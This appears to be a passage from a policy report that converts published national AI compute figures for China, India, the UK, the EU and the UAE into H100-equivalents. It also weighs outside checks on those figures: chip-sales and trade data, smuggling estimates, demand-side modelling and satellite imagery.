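A much larger uncertainty is how many of the chips are working. IndiaAI's letter to providers listed 7,418 GPUs in use. Even if all of them were B200s, they would amount to only about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

### The UAE

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are the best-documented part of the Emirati plans. TrendForce estimates that a 72-chip GB300 server draws 140 kilowatts, according to The Times of Israel. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 1,430 servers, or about 103,000 chips.

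With Epoch AI's median allowance of 14 per cent for other equipment, the number falls to about 90,000 chips. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100s and treats the GB300 as equivalent, so 90,000 chips come to 228,000 H100-equivalents. The other assumptions give these results:

| Assumption about the 200 megawatts | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to GB300 servers | 103,000 | 260,000 |
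| IT power, with 14% for other equipment | 90,000 | 228,000 |
| IT power, with 35% for other equipment | 76,000 | 193,000 |
| Whole-site power, inefficient cooling, 14% for other equipment | 53,000 | 134,000 |
| Whole-site power, inefficient cooling, 35% for other equipment | 45,000 | 113,000 |
| IT power, with 14% for other equipment, but H100s instead of GB300s | 138,000 | 138,000 |

The 200 megawatts probably cover only the computers, so the most likely range is 193,000 to 260,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* uses 253,000, which equals 100,000 GB300s.

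Other rules of thumb give different counts. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) suggests that a gigawatt can run roughly a million top-end Nvidia GPUs, or 200,000 in the first 200 megawatts. That allows one kilowatt per chip, which is less than even an H100's share of its server, so the estimate is too high for GB300s. The Saudi company Humain plans 27,000 GPUs for 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate the Emirati buildings would hold only 64,000. Humain's figure probably includes more overhead, and some of its chips will be a newer model that uses more power.

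The same difficulty arises when companies disclose only power. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that this means IT power and estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. On that estimate, OpenAI had about as much compute as China officially reported for the whole country at the same date.

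The type of chip matters more for the later phases. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026), GB300 systems lead Nvidia's shipments of complete server racks in 2026, and the next generation, Vera Rubin, takes over in 2027. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will provide about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is eight times the compute of the first phase for five times the power.

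A limit expressed in chips likewise allows more compute as chips improve. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* treats the UAE's reported 500,000 chips a year as an import quota. On the EU tender's scale, a year's quota would equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents if filled with GB300 systems and 3.6 million if filled with Vera Rubin systems. The UAE could therefore import over 50% more compute without Washington raising the quota.

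### The EU's own H100-equivalents

The EU's tender already uses H100-equivalents, but its unit differs slightly from the one used for the other countries. If all seven gigafactories reached their minimum size in the second phase, they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total by the tender's measure. If bidders used B200s, which the tender's index favours, that would be about 430,000 on the other scale.

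### The converted figures

The ranges in this table cover only uncertainty about the conversion. They don't allow for chips that are missing, idle or counted twice.

| Published figure | Scope | Date | Status | Unit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2,592 EFLOPS | National total | September 2026 | Presented as existing | FP16 speed | 1.3–2.6 million |
| China, 9,800 EFLOPS | National total | 2030 | Target | Speed, format not stated | 2.5–9.9 million |
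| India, 45,081 chips | Public portal | Probably mid-2026 | Contracted | Chips of mixed types | 49,000–55,000 |
| UK, 21 AI exaflops | Public pool | 2025 | Operating | FP8 speed with sparsity | 5,300–6,300 |
| UK, 420 AI exaflops | Public pool | 2030 | Target | Same, if the unit stays fixed | 56,000–106,000 |
| EU, seven gigafactories | Planned sites | About 2029 | Collecting bids | Tender's H100-equivalents | 430,000–600,000 |
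| UAE, 200 megawatts | Part of one site | December 2026 | Built, being tested | Electrical power | 113,000–260,000 |

The upper figure for the UK in 2025 includes Dawn.

### Why the result is not a ranking

Sorting this table by its last column puts China first and the UK last, but that order mostly reflects how much hardware each government chose to include.

The UK's figure depends heavily on whether private compute is counted. Its 2030 target is a public pool of about 106,000 H100-equivalents. The government also forecasts that the country will need 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by then, nearly all of them private. If companies built all 6 gigawatts and filled them with GB300s, they would hold about 6.8 million H100-equivalents, 64 times the public target. This is an upper limit, because such sites also house other equipment. Still, the gap between the two UK figures is larger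 than most of the gaps between countries in the table.

The UK government's *Compute Evidence Annex* models AI compute supply and demand for the whole country, which is closer to what a fair comparison with China would need.

Including planned sites can also distort comparisons between countries. If all 5 gigawatts of the UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi were filled with today's GB300s, it would hold about 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Including this figure would put the UAE at more than twice China's current total, although only 200 megawatts of the campus is finished.

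The kind of access also differs, which is why Prabhakar and colleagues count public and private machines separately. A British academic can apply for time on Isambard-AI but has no right to use a company's cluster. Another country's security analysts might care much more about the company's cluster, so they would want a different total from the academic, and both totals would be correct.

The National Data Administration's annual report ranks China's AI computing capacity second in the world, according to Global Times. China may well be second, but its own figure of 1,590 EFLOPS isn't enough to establish that, because such a ranking also depends on estimates for the many countries that don't publish a total.

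### What peak speed leaves out

Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to do very different things with them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues this using two imaginary countries that have 2 million each. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, concentrated in a few data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million mostly weaker chips, and its 50,000 best are spread across several clusters. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of frontier models.

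One reason chips run below their peak speed is that they have to fetch a model's stored values from memory before calculating with them, and the fetching often takes longer than the calculation. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs to perform about 295 operations on each byte to reach its full FP16 speed. When it serves one user at a time, it performs roughly one operation per byte and runs at about 0.3 per cent of its peak. Operators avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, but memory often still limits the chip's speed.

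ChinaTalk's figures support this point less well than they seem to. It compares the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, 3.2 terabytes a second, with the 8 terabytes a second of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. But the Huawei chip also calculates more slowly, at roughly 780 TFLOPS in FP16. For each H100-equivalent of speed, it has about 4.1 terabytes a second of bandwidth, compared with 3.5 for a B200. A country that used Huawei chips to match the total speed of a rival's B200s would therefore have slightly more memory bandwidth.

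Nvidia's H20 is an even clearer example. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia cut the chip's FP16 speed to 148 TFLOPS but gave it faster memory than the H100. Matching one H100's FP16 speed takes 6.7 H20s, which together can read about eight times as much data per second from memory. China's total therefore probably understates what its H20s can do when they run finished models. This will matter more if such work takes up 85 per cent of China's AI computing by 2030, as predicted by Liu Wenqiang, the research-centre vice-president whom Xinhua quotes.

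The links between chips are a stronger argument for ChinaTalk's view. Eight B200s can read a combined 64 terabytes a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes a second with one another. Chips regularly have to stop and share results during training, and a country that uses four times as many chips to reach the same total speed has more sharing to do. H100-equivalents don't account for this. Nvidia's H800, an earlier export version, counts as exactly one H100 although its links are less than half as fast.

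Software can partly compensate for slow links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and designed its software around the limitation. But that cluster was fairly small, so it isn't good evidence that tens of thousands of weaker chips would work equally well together.

Software also determines how close a chip gets to its peak. Programmers have been optimising code for Nvidia's chips since 2007, and newer suppliers have had less time to remove delays in their software. In a pool like India's, with chips from several makers, code written for one maker's chips may also need changes before it runs well on another's.

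A British example shows how far a headline speed can exceed the speed available for useful work. According to the UK government, developers released 165 models in 2024 that had each taken more than "100,000 exaFLOPs" to train. In this case, exaFLOPs measure total operations (10^23) rather than operations per second. At its headline speed of 21 AI exaflops, the AI Research Resource could perform 10^23 operations in 79 minutes. Isambard-AI's peak in FP16 without sparsity is 5.4 exaflops. If the software reached 40 per cent of that peak, the same work would take about 13 hours.

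Finally, a country's stated speed, and therefore its total in H100-equivalents, would be the same if half its hardware were idle. This matters for China, where CAICT found that hardware use was uneven.

### Other ways to measure national compute

The oldest common scale is the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which has the advantage of using measured speeds. Each machine has to solve the same large set of equations in FP64. In June 2025, Isambard-AI came 11th with 216.5 petaflops, while the American machine El Capitan led with 1.742 exaflops, according to ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?* The eight-fold gap is meaningful because both machines ran the same test.

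The TOP500 has serious gaps as a measure of national AI capacity. It ranks machines by FP64 performance, which matters little for most AI work, and operators choose whether to enter. No Chinese machine has been in the top ten since June 2023, which reflects China's secrecy more than its hardware. Most large corporate AI clusters don't appear on the list.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has worked on the problem for several years. Its *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that governments lacked the data to compare their AI compute. It encouraged them to assess more than raw capacity, including whether people had the skills and access to use it and whether the supply was secure.

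A later OECD paper, *Measuring Domestic Public Cloud Compute Availability for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses information from large cloud providers to find out which countries have cloud regions with AI chips. This approach is more practical because anyone can repeat the survey without asking a government for help. But a cloud region may contain a few hundred chips or many thousands, so the number of regions is a poor guide to total capacity. The method also misses companies' private clusters and supercomputers such as Isambard-AI.

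Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) use similar information in *AI Compute Sovereignty* to examine who controls the hardware. They separate the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that provides the service, and the nationality of the chip supplier. Stargate UAE is in the UAE, but its operators are largely American and its chip supplier is American. Isambard-AI is in Britain and has a British operator, but it also depends on American chips. Separating the three avoids assigning each machine to a single country, which is where a simple national total is most misleading. The method doesn't measure how much compute there is, so it complements H100-equivalents.

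Clancy and Naugle try to combine quantity and control. They would measure national power in AI by total computing speed in zettaFLOPS (1,000 EFLOPS each) and by the number of frontier models a country has in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. Their sovereignty ratio would cover models as well as compute. They present these measures as notional and haven't yet calculated them for real countries.

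The proposal doesn't specify a number format, and analysts would have to settle on one before using the proposal. China's total at the end of 2025 was 1.59 zettaFLOPS in its own unit but would be about 6.4 in the UK's. The choice of format has less effect on the share under national control, as long as the analyst uses the same format for the numerator and denominator.

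## Checking the figures from outside

Outsiders can estimate a country's AI compute by tracking chips from factory to data centre or by working backwards from the AI services people use. China is the best test of these methods because it publishes a national total. At the end of 2025 that total was 1,590 EFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the chip speeds behind it exclude sparsity. The leading outside estimates put the hardware in China at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. They support the rough size of the official figure, but their error ranges are too wide to reveal an exaggeration of a third.

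### Chip sales and company accounts

Most outside estimates begin with the chipmakers' accounts, because few buyers publish what they own. The makers rarely disclose exact sales either, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's and AMD's reported revenue to estimate how many chips of each type they sold. It then assigns the chips to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large orders.

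Like CAICT's shipment formula, a sales count includes hardware that is not yet in use. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The finished servers must then reach a data centre, and installing them can take weeks or months more.

Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips bought by companies based in mainland China, wherever they install them, though most of the chips are probably in the country. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, Epoch AI counts them as the provider's.

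### Trade data

Customs records are a better guide to where chips are. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so an analyst can follow exports from there and add what China makes itself. By this method, 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share of the chips themselves is higher, about 18 per cent, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The average chip in China is therefore a little more than half as fast as the world average.

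Trade statistics were not designed for checking national compute figures. Nvidia's servers fall under one customs code and its accelerator cards under another, but the codes can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Many chips also cross borders inside finished products. The United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). Those imports and domestic production together account for about half the chips the country used.

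China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the $3.2 billion gap as a possible sign of smuggling. By tracing individual shipments, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, or less than half a per cent of that gap. Such tracing can, however, reveal routes and companies that national totals can't.

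Hong Kong is another problem because it is a separate customs territory and CAICT leaves it out of China's total. In November 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage there, awaiting shipment to the mainland. They equal 600,000 H100s, or 23 per cent of China's official total for September. An analyst who counted exports to Hong Kong as Chinese capacity would include all of them, though none was running.

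### ChinaTalk's count of chips

The most detailed public attempt to add everything up is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article rounds the result to 2.7 million. More than a third of the total is foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
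| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Subtotal in China | 1,816,000 | |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is most confident about the legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies. The largest item is Nvidia's H20. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of them, and each counts as 0.15 of an H100, so together they are equivalent to 224,000 H100s. The H800, which matches the H100's speed, adds another 116,000. The number of A100s is less certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, whereas it made the later export versions for China.

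Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, each about a third as fast as an H100, and 650,000 of the newer 910C, each about three-quarters as fast. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a similar total, with 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Alibaba's chip unit comes next, with 70,500 H100-equivalents. Some figures for smaller makers stop in mid-2025, so this estimate of Chinese-made compute may be slightly low for the end of the year.

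The capacity rented abroad is the least certain item. ChinaTalk estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every uncertain input thousands of times and records the spread of results. The inputs included known clusters, such as one in Malaysia that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and a multiplier for clusters nobody has found. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower end judged more likely.

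Some individual deals are public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100s per B200, these chips are equivalent to 37,500 H100s, or about 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented capacity. Such rentals are generally legal under current US rules.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this foreign capacity for large training runs, because of long-distance communication delays. That argument is weak, since a training run can take place entirely within one foreign data centre. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models in South-East Asia. The rented chips therefore matter for judging China's AI developers, but they don't belong in a comparison with the official total, which covers hardware in mainland China.

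### How many chips were smuggled?

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher than ChinaTalk's. *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

The estimate combines two methods. One follows chips out of legitimate supply chains, using indictments and investigative reporting. The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that:

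- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's records of its sites covered only about 86,000. Epoch AI rates the missing 50,000 at 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Courts haven't tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But many cases probably never become public. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diversion, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. For the same known cases, a 10 per cent detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate.

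The other method starts from the black market in China. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Blending the two distributions produces the published figure of 660,000.

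ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree more about the type of chip than the number. For 2025, ChinaTalk counts 216,000 smuggled chips and Epoch AI 280,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half of them were from Nvidia's fast Blackwell generation, which raises its total for the year to 480,000 H100-equivalents, against ChinaTalk's 312,000. New evidence can shift these figures a lot. After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

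### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing China's AI services need. The result, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, was almost the same as the total from counting chips. Nick Corvino, who made this estimate, and Aqib Zakaria, who counted the chips, didn't compare results until both had finished.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Running finished models takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for 45,000, the number in which Corvino has least confidence.
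2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. If a training chip works for four months at 80 per cent utilisation, it supplies 2,336 hours, so the work requires another 128,000 chips.
4. Together, these make about 558,000. Dividing by 20 per cent, the assumed utilisation of every AI chip China has bought, gives 2.8 million.

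Each of the first three steps involves guesswork. To estimate training compute, for example, Corvino started from the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised that figure by half because he suspects that Chinese developers under-report, and then guessed how many such runs other companies carry out.

The total depends most on the last step. A rate of 10 per cent would give 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million. The step also appears to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 per cent as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs. About 271,000 chips are in use at an average moment, with 237,000 running models and 34,000 training them. Dividing that by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million, half the published result.

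ChinaTalk's total would still be right if the 20 per cent meant the share of chips in service, including idle ones. But then four out of five Chinese AI chips would be in transit, in reserve or waiting to be switched on, which is hard to reconcile with the shortages that Chinese AI companies describe in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. It is still possible, because many chips went to scattered data centres that few developers want to use, as ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* reports.

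The demand-side estimate is therefore weak support for the chip count. It also cannot be limited to mainland China, because some of the services it includes run on rented foreign machines.

### Does the official total hold up?

There are several estimates of the hardware in China at the end of 2025, excluding rented capacity. Epoch AI doesn't present its own total in this form, but the known smuggling allegations equal roughly a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. This implies that the legal and domestic compute came to 1.1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and adding the 660,000 smuggled gives about 1.8 million. If China's 10 per cent share in Epoch AI's customs data also held for the world's stock of about 20 million, the total would be roughly 2 million.

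| Estimate for the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents in China |
|---|---|
| Official total, without sparsity | 1.61 million |
| Official total, with sparsity | 0.80 million |
| ChinaTalk, without rented capacity | 1.82 million |
| Epoch AI, including smuggled chips | About 1.8 million |
| 10 per cent of the world's stock | About 2 million |

Without sparsity, the official total is 11 per cent below ChinaTalk's. ChinaTalk calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds and the government uses FP16, but this makes little difference because most of the chips have about the same speed relative to an H100 in both formats.

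The outside estimates rule out some readings of the official figure. If the 1,590 EFLOPS were in FP32, China would have had 24 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had. If they were in FP8 with sparsity, China would have had only 400,000, about a third of the chips it bought legally or made itself. FP16 is the only common format that fits. It fits better without sparsity, because FP16 with sparsity would imply 0.80 million H100-equivalents, well below even the total for legal and domestic chips. An undercount that large is possible, but it would mean that the government's survey missed a great deal of hardware.

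The close match on the total is much weaker evidence, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, and both relied on the same earlier study of smuggling by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Given the smuggling range alone, Epoch AI's total could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.8 million.

The official and outside counts also cover different hardware, so errors could cancel out. Data-centre operators may have reported older or smaller chips that ChinaTalk leaves out. They may also have omitted chips in warehouses and company server rooms, or smuggled chips whose origin they didn't want to explain. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, according to Epoch AI, so operators may have reported some of them. If they reported none, the official total should be compared only with the 1.1 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents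 that were legal or Chinese-made, and it would be 18 to 45 per cent too high.

The official growth rate fits outside estimates less well than the official total does. Between June and December 2025 the total rose by 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100-equivalents. Half of Huawei's output for the year would supply about 310,000, and half of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate about 240,000. Even adding everything the smaller Chinese chipmakers had sold up to then, about 200,000, brings the sum to only 750,000. The gap could be explained by chips bought earlier but installed in those months, or by machines already running that officials counted for the first time.

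### From 45 per cent to 15 per cent

CAICT estimated that China had 45 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2021. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters, put China's share at about 15 per cent and the American share at about 75 per cent in early 2025. The two estimates differ in date, method and coverage, so they conflict less than they appear to.

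The date explains part of the difference. American cloud companies bought enormous numbers of chips after 2022, while US export controls kept the best ones out of China. CAICT's own estimate of China's share had fallen to 33 per cent by 2023.

Differences in method probably explain much of the rest. CAICT's shipment formula includes many small installations, whereas Epoch AI counted only clusters with at least 1 per cent of the speed of the largest one at the time. Epoch AI's threshold favours a country where a few giant companies own most of the hardware. CAICT may have missed many of the chips that such companies design for themselves. Google's custom chips alone now add up to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is about twice the hardware in China at the end of 2025.

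CAICT's American figure for 2021 looks low. China's 104 EFLOPS were 45 per cent of the world total, so the 28 per cent CAICT gave the United States comes to 65 EFLOPS in FP32. If CAICT halved FP16 speeds to convert them to FP32, the entire country had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's 15 per cent comes from a database that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Chinese clusters are harder to find. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used the same data, described the Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates and left China out of their chart of planned clusters. But the customs estimate of 10 per cent doesn't depend on finding clusters, so incomplete coverage is unlikely to be the main reason for China's low share.

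A machine's location also doesn't show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that customers can reach many of the machines remotely. If ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity is right, China has access to about 14 per cent of the world's compute, although only 9 per cent is on its territory.

### What satellites can see

Analysts can check a particular site with satellite images, but not with national statistics. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains the method. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers to work out the site's total power. They check the result against permits and company statements.

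Epoch AI's list has grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Most are in the United States, and the list still covers a minority of the world's AI compute. Its figures also show capacity rather than use, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of that capacity.

The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows it from bare land in October 2023. Analysts treated details such as coloured streaks from moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars as signs that a building was running. One building was running in June 2025, a second in May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch AI estimates that together they had 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

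The power estimate is based on visible equipment, but the chip estimate depends on assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which need far more power than Nvidia's latest chips to reach the same speed. Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee and the largest on the list, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and uses 1,246 megawatts. If Horinger's chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the number of chips in the buildings, Epoch AI also assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were filled, the share reported for the wider district, which may not hold for this site.

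Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, puts the Horinger data center at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The August figure is 5.5 per cent, and a fourth building, expected to open in December, would raise it to 7 per cent.

Huawei's site in Horinger also allows a limited check on a claim by Hohhot's government, which reported about 120 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for the five years to 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the site at the end of that period was 19,000 H100-equivalents, or 19 EFLOPS in FP16. Other data centres in the city would therefore have had to supply about 100 EFLOPS. Several large companies have sites there, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but an analyst could look for the remaining capacity at those sites.

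Checking the national total in the same way would take much more work. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents come to 80 EFLOPS, about 3 per cent of the official figure for September 2026. The government counted 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips in mid-2026 but hasn't published a list. If it did, analysts could inspect images of every site and estimate its power.

In the Gulf, satellite images are useful mainly for checking construction dates. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the research group the Federation of American Scientists, examined the data centre that Khazna announced in October 2024 for Ajman, in the UAE. It compared the company's announcements with a series of images and found inconsistencies between the two. It concluded that official timelines and permits aren't reliable enough on their own.

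Images show much less about what is inside a data centre, including the number and model of its chips, which they can't reveal. For this reason, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images were of limited use for tracking compute. FAS accepts this but argues that images can still support a rough estimate of capacity. In hot, dry places like the UAE, operators may put electrical substations indoors, which would leave analysts with one less clue. Images could confirm that the first buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus are finished, but not how many of the licensed Nvidia chips have arrived. If the UAE puts future halls underground, analysts may have only cooling equipment and power lines to work from.

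### Why the TOP500 is a poor check

The TOP500 is an even weaker check on China's total, because it uses an FP64 test and entry is voluntary. China had more than 200 machines on the list in 2020 and fewer than 50 by June 2025, although its AI capacity grew many times over in that period. The 2020 count was also misleading, because many of the entries were ordinary server clusters at internet companies.

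Chinese institutions have kept their most powerful supercomputers off the TOP500 list. Specialists believe Sunway OceanLight, in Qingdao, passed one exaflop in FP64 in 2021, and scientists have published work done on it, but its operators never submitted a result. The operators of Tianhe-3, a similar machine in Tianjin, never submitted one either. Observers usually attribute this to US sanctions, since a high ranking could draw attention to a machine's chips and suppliers.

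LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer described in June 2026, doesn't make the list a better guide to China's AI capacity. Chinese statistics count supercomputers separately from intelligent computing, so the ministry's AI figure may not include the machine. Even if it did, LineShine would be a small part of the total. El Capitan, the list's American leader in 2025, has about 44,500 AMD chips with a combined FP16 peak of roughly 44 EFLOPS. A Chinese machine of that size would equal about 2 per cent of the 2,185 EFLOPS that the ministry reported for June 2026.

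## What other states can learn from these figures

From the published figures, another government can learn roughly how much AI hardware a country has or wants, but not where the hardware is or what people are doing with it. Some of the gaps would cost nothing to fill, while governments leave others on purpose. The table applies the six questions to a leading figure from each case:

| | China, 2,592 EFLOPS | India, 45,081 chips | UK, 420 AI exaflops | EU, seven gigafactories | UAE, 5 gigawatts |
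|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | Industry ministry | IndiaAI, a government unit | Science and technology department | EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body | Emirati and US governments |
| Whose hardware? | The whole country's | 14 companies' chips on a public portal | Public machines for researchers and small firms | Mostly private sites with public customers | One campus, mainly for American users |
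| At what date? | End of September 2026 | Undated, probably mid-2026 | 2030 | About 2029 | None for the full campus |
| At what status? | Presented as existing | Contracted | Target, with 21 operating in 2025 | Collecting bids | 200 megawatts built and in testing, the rest under revision |
| In what unit? | Operations per second, format not stated | Chips, listed by type | Operations per second, format not stated | H100-equivalents, with a published formula | Electrical power |
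| Can an outsider check it? | Only its rough size | Provider by provider, but not whether chips are installed | Yes for Isambard-AI, not yet for the rest | Once operators list their chips | Construction yes, chips no |

All five figures have a known official issuer, but every other row of the table has a serious gap. Some of the gaps in the unit row are avoidable. China's industry ministry and the UK government both publish computing speeds without giving the number format, although China's data agency and the Isambard-AI team have each stated it.

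Governments have already shown how to fill almost every gap in the table. India lists its chips by type and supplier, the EU has a conversion formula, and Japan gives the number format and opening month of its ABCI 3.0 supercomputer. China's survey forms distinguish finished sites from planned ones, though the ministry's announcements don't.

The figures that are easiest for outsiders to check cover the least hardware. Anyone can recalculate Isambard-AI's speed from its number of chips to within a few per cent, but the machine has only about 0.2 per cent of the compute in China's official total. The UK, EU and UAE figures mostly describe hardware that doesn't exist yet, so they are better evidence of what those governments intend than of what anyone there could train today.

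### What the figures already do

Like a declaration, each of these figures puts a government on record, so outsiders can compare later statements with earlier ones. In March 2026, for example, anyone could see that the 20,000 extra GPUs India's IT minister had promised in February were not yet in the country's count.

China's figures are also frequent. Its two agencies published totals for five dates between December 2025 and September 2026. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, file most of their routine declarations once a year.

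Outsiders already check independent estimates against the Chinese total. When ChinaTalk published its count of China's chips, a reader posted a link to an official speech that gave the 1.59 million PFLOPS figure and asked whether it affected the estimate. The official total was 11 per cent below ChinaTalk's count of the hardware in China. The closeness of the two figures does not prove that either is correct, but a government that claimed five times as much compute as it had would now have to explain why its figure disagreed with the chip-sales data.

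A published total can also calm exaggerated fears, which is one purpose of a confidence-building measure. An American official might worry, for example, that China has secretly overtaken the United States in AI hardware. China's own figure for the end of 2025 comes to at most 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Estimates from Stanford University and other policy analysts, cited in The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, put the American share of the world's capacity at 50 to 75 per cent. That is 10 to 15 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or at least six times China's figure.

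A state could publish a false total to create this impression, but deliberate falsification is less likely in China's case because officials use the same series for their own planning. The five-year plan for the industry starts from the 1,590 EFLOPS. To mislead foreigners by a large factor, the ministry would have to mislead its own planners too or keep a second set of figures. Local officials could still exaggerate what they report to Beijing.

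### What a national total leaves out

A country's largest cluster matters more for training a frontier model than its total compute. China's 2.6 million H100-equivalents could be 26 clusters of 100,000 or 260 clusters of 10,000, and the first would be far more useful for training one very large model. The ministry's count of 52 sites with more than 10,000 chips helps a little, but it gives no upper limit on their size.

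A national total is also too coarse to reveal a single project. A training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 4 per cent of China's reported capacity. Outside estimates of the country's hardware are uncertain by far more than that, so officials could leave such a cluster out of the total without anyone noticing. If they included it, the total still wouldn't show whether the cluster was training a model, serving a shopping app or standing idle.

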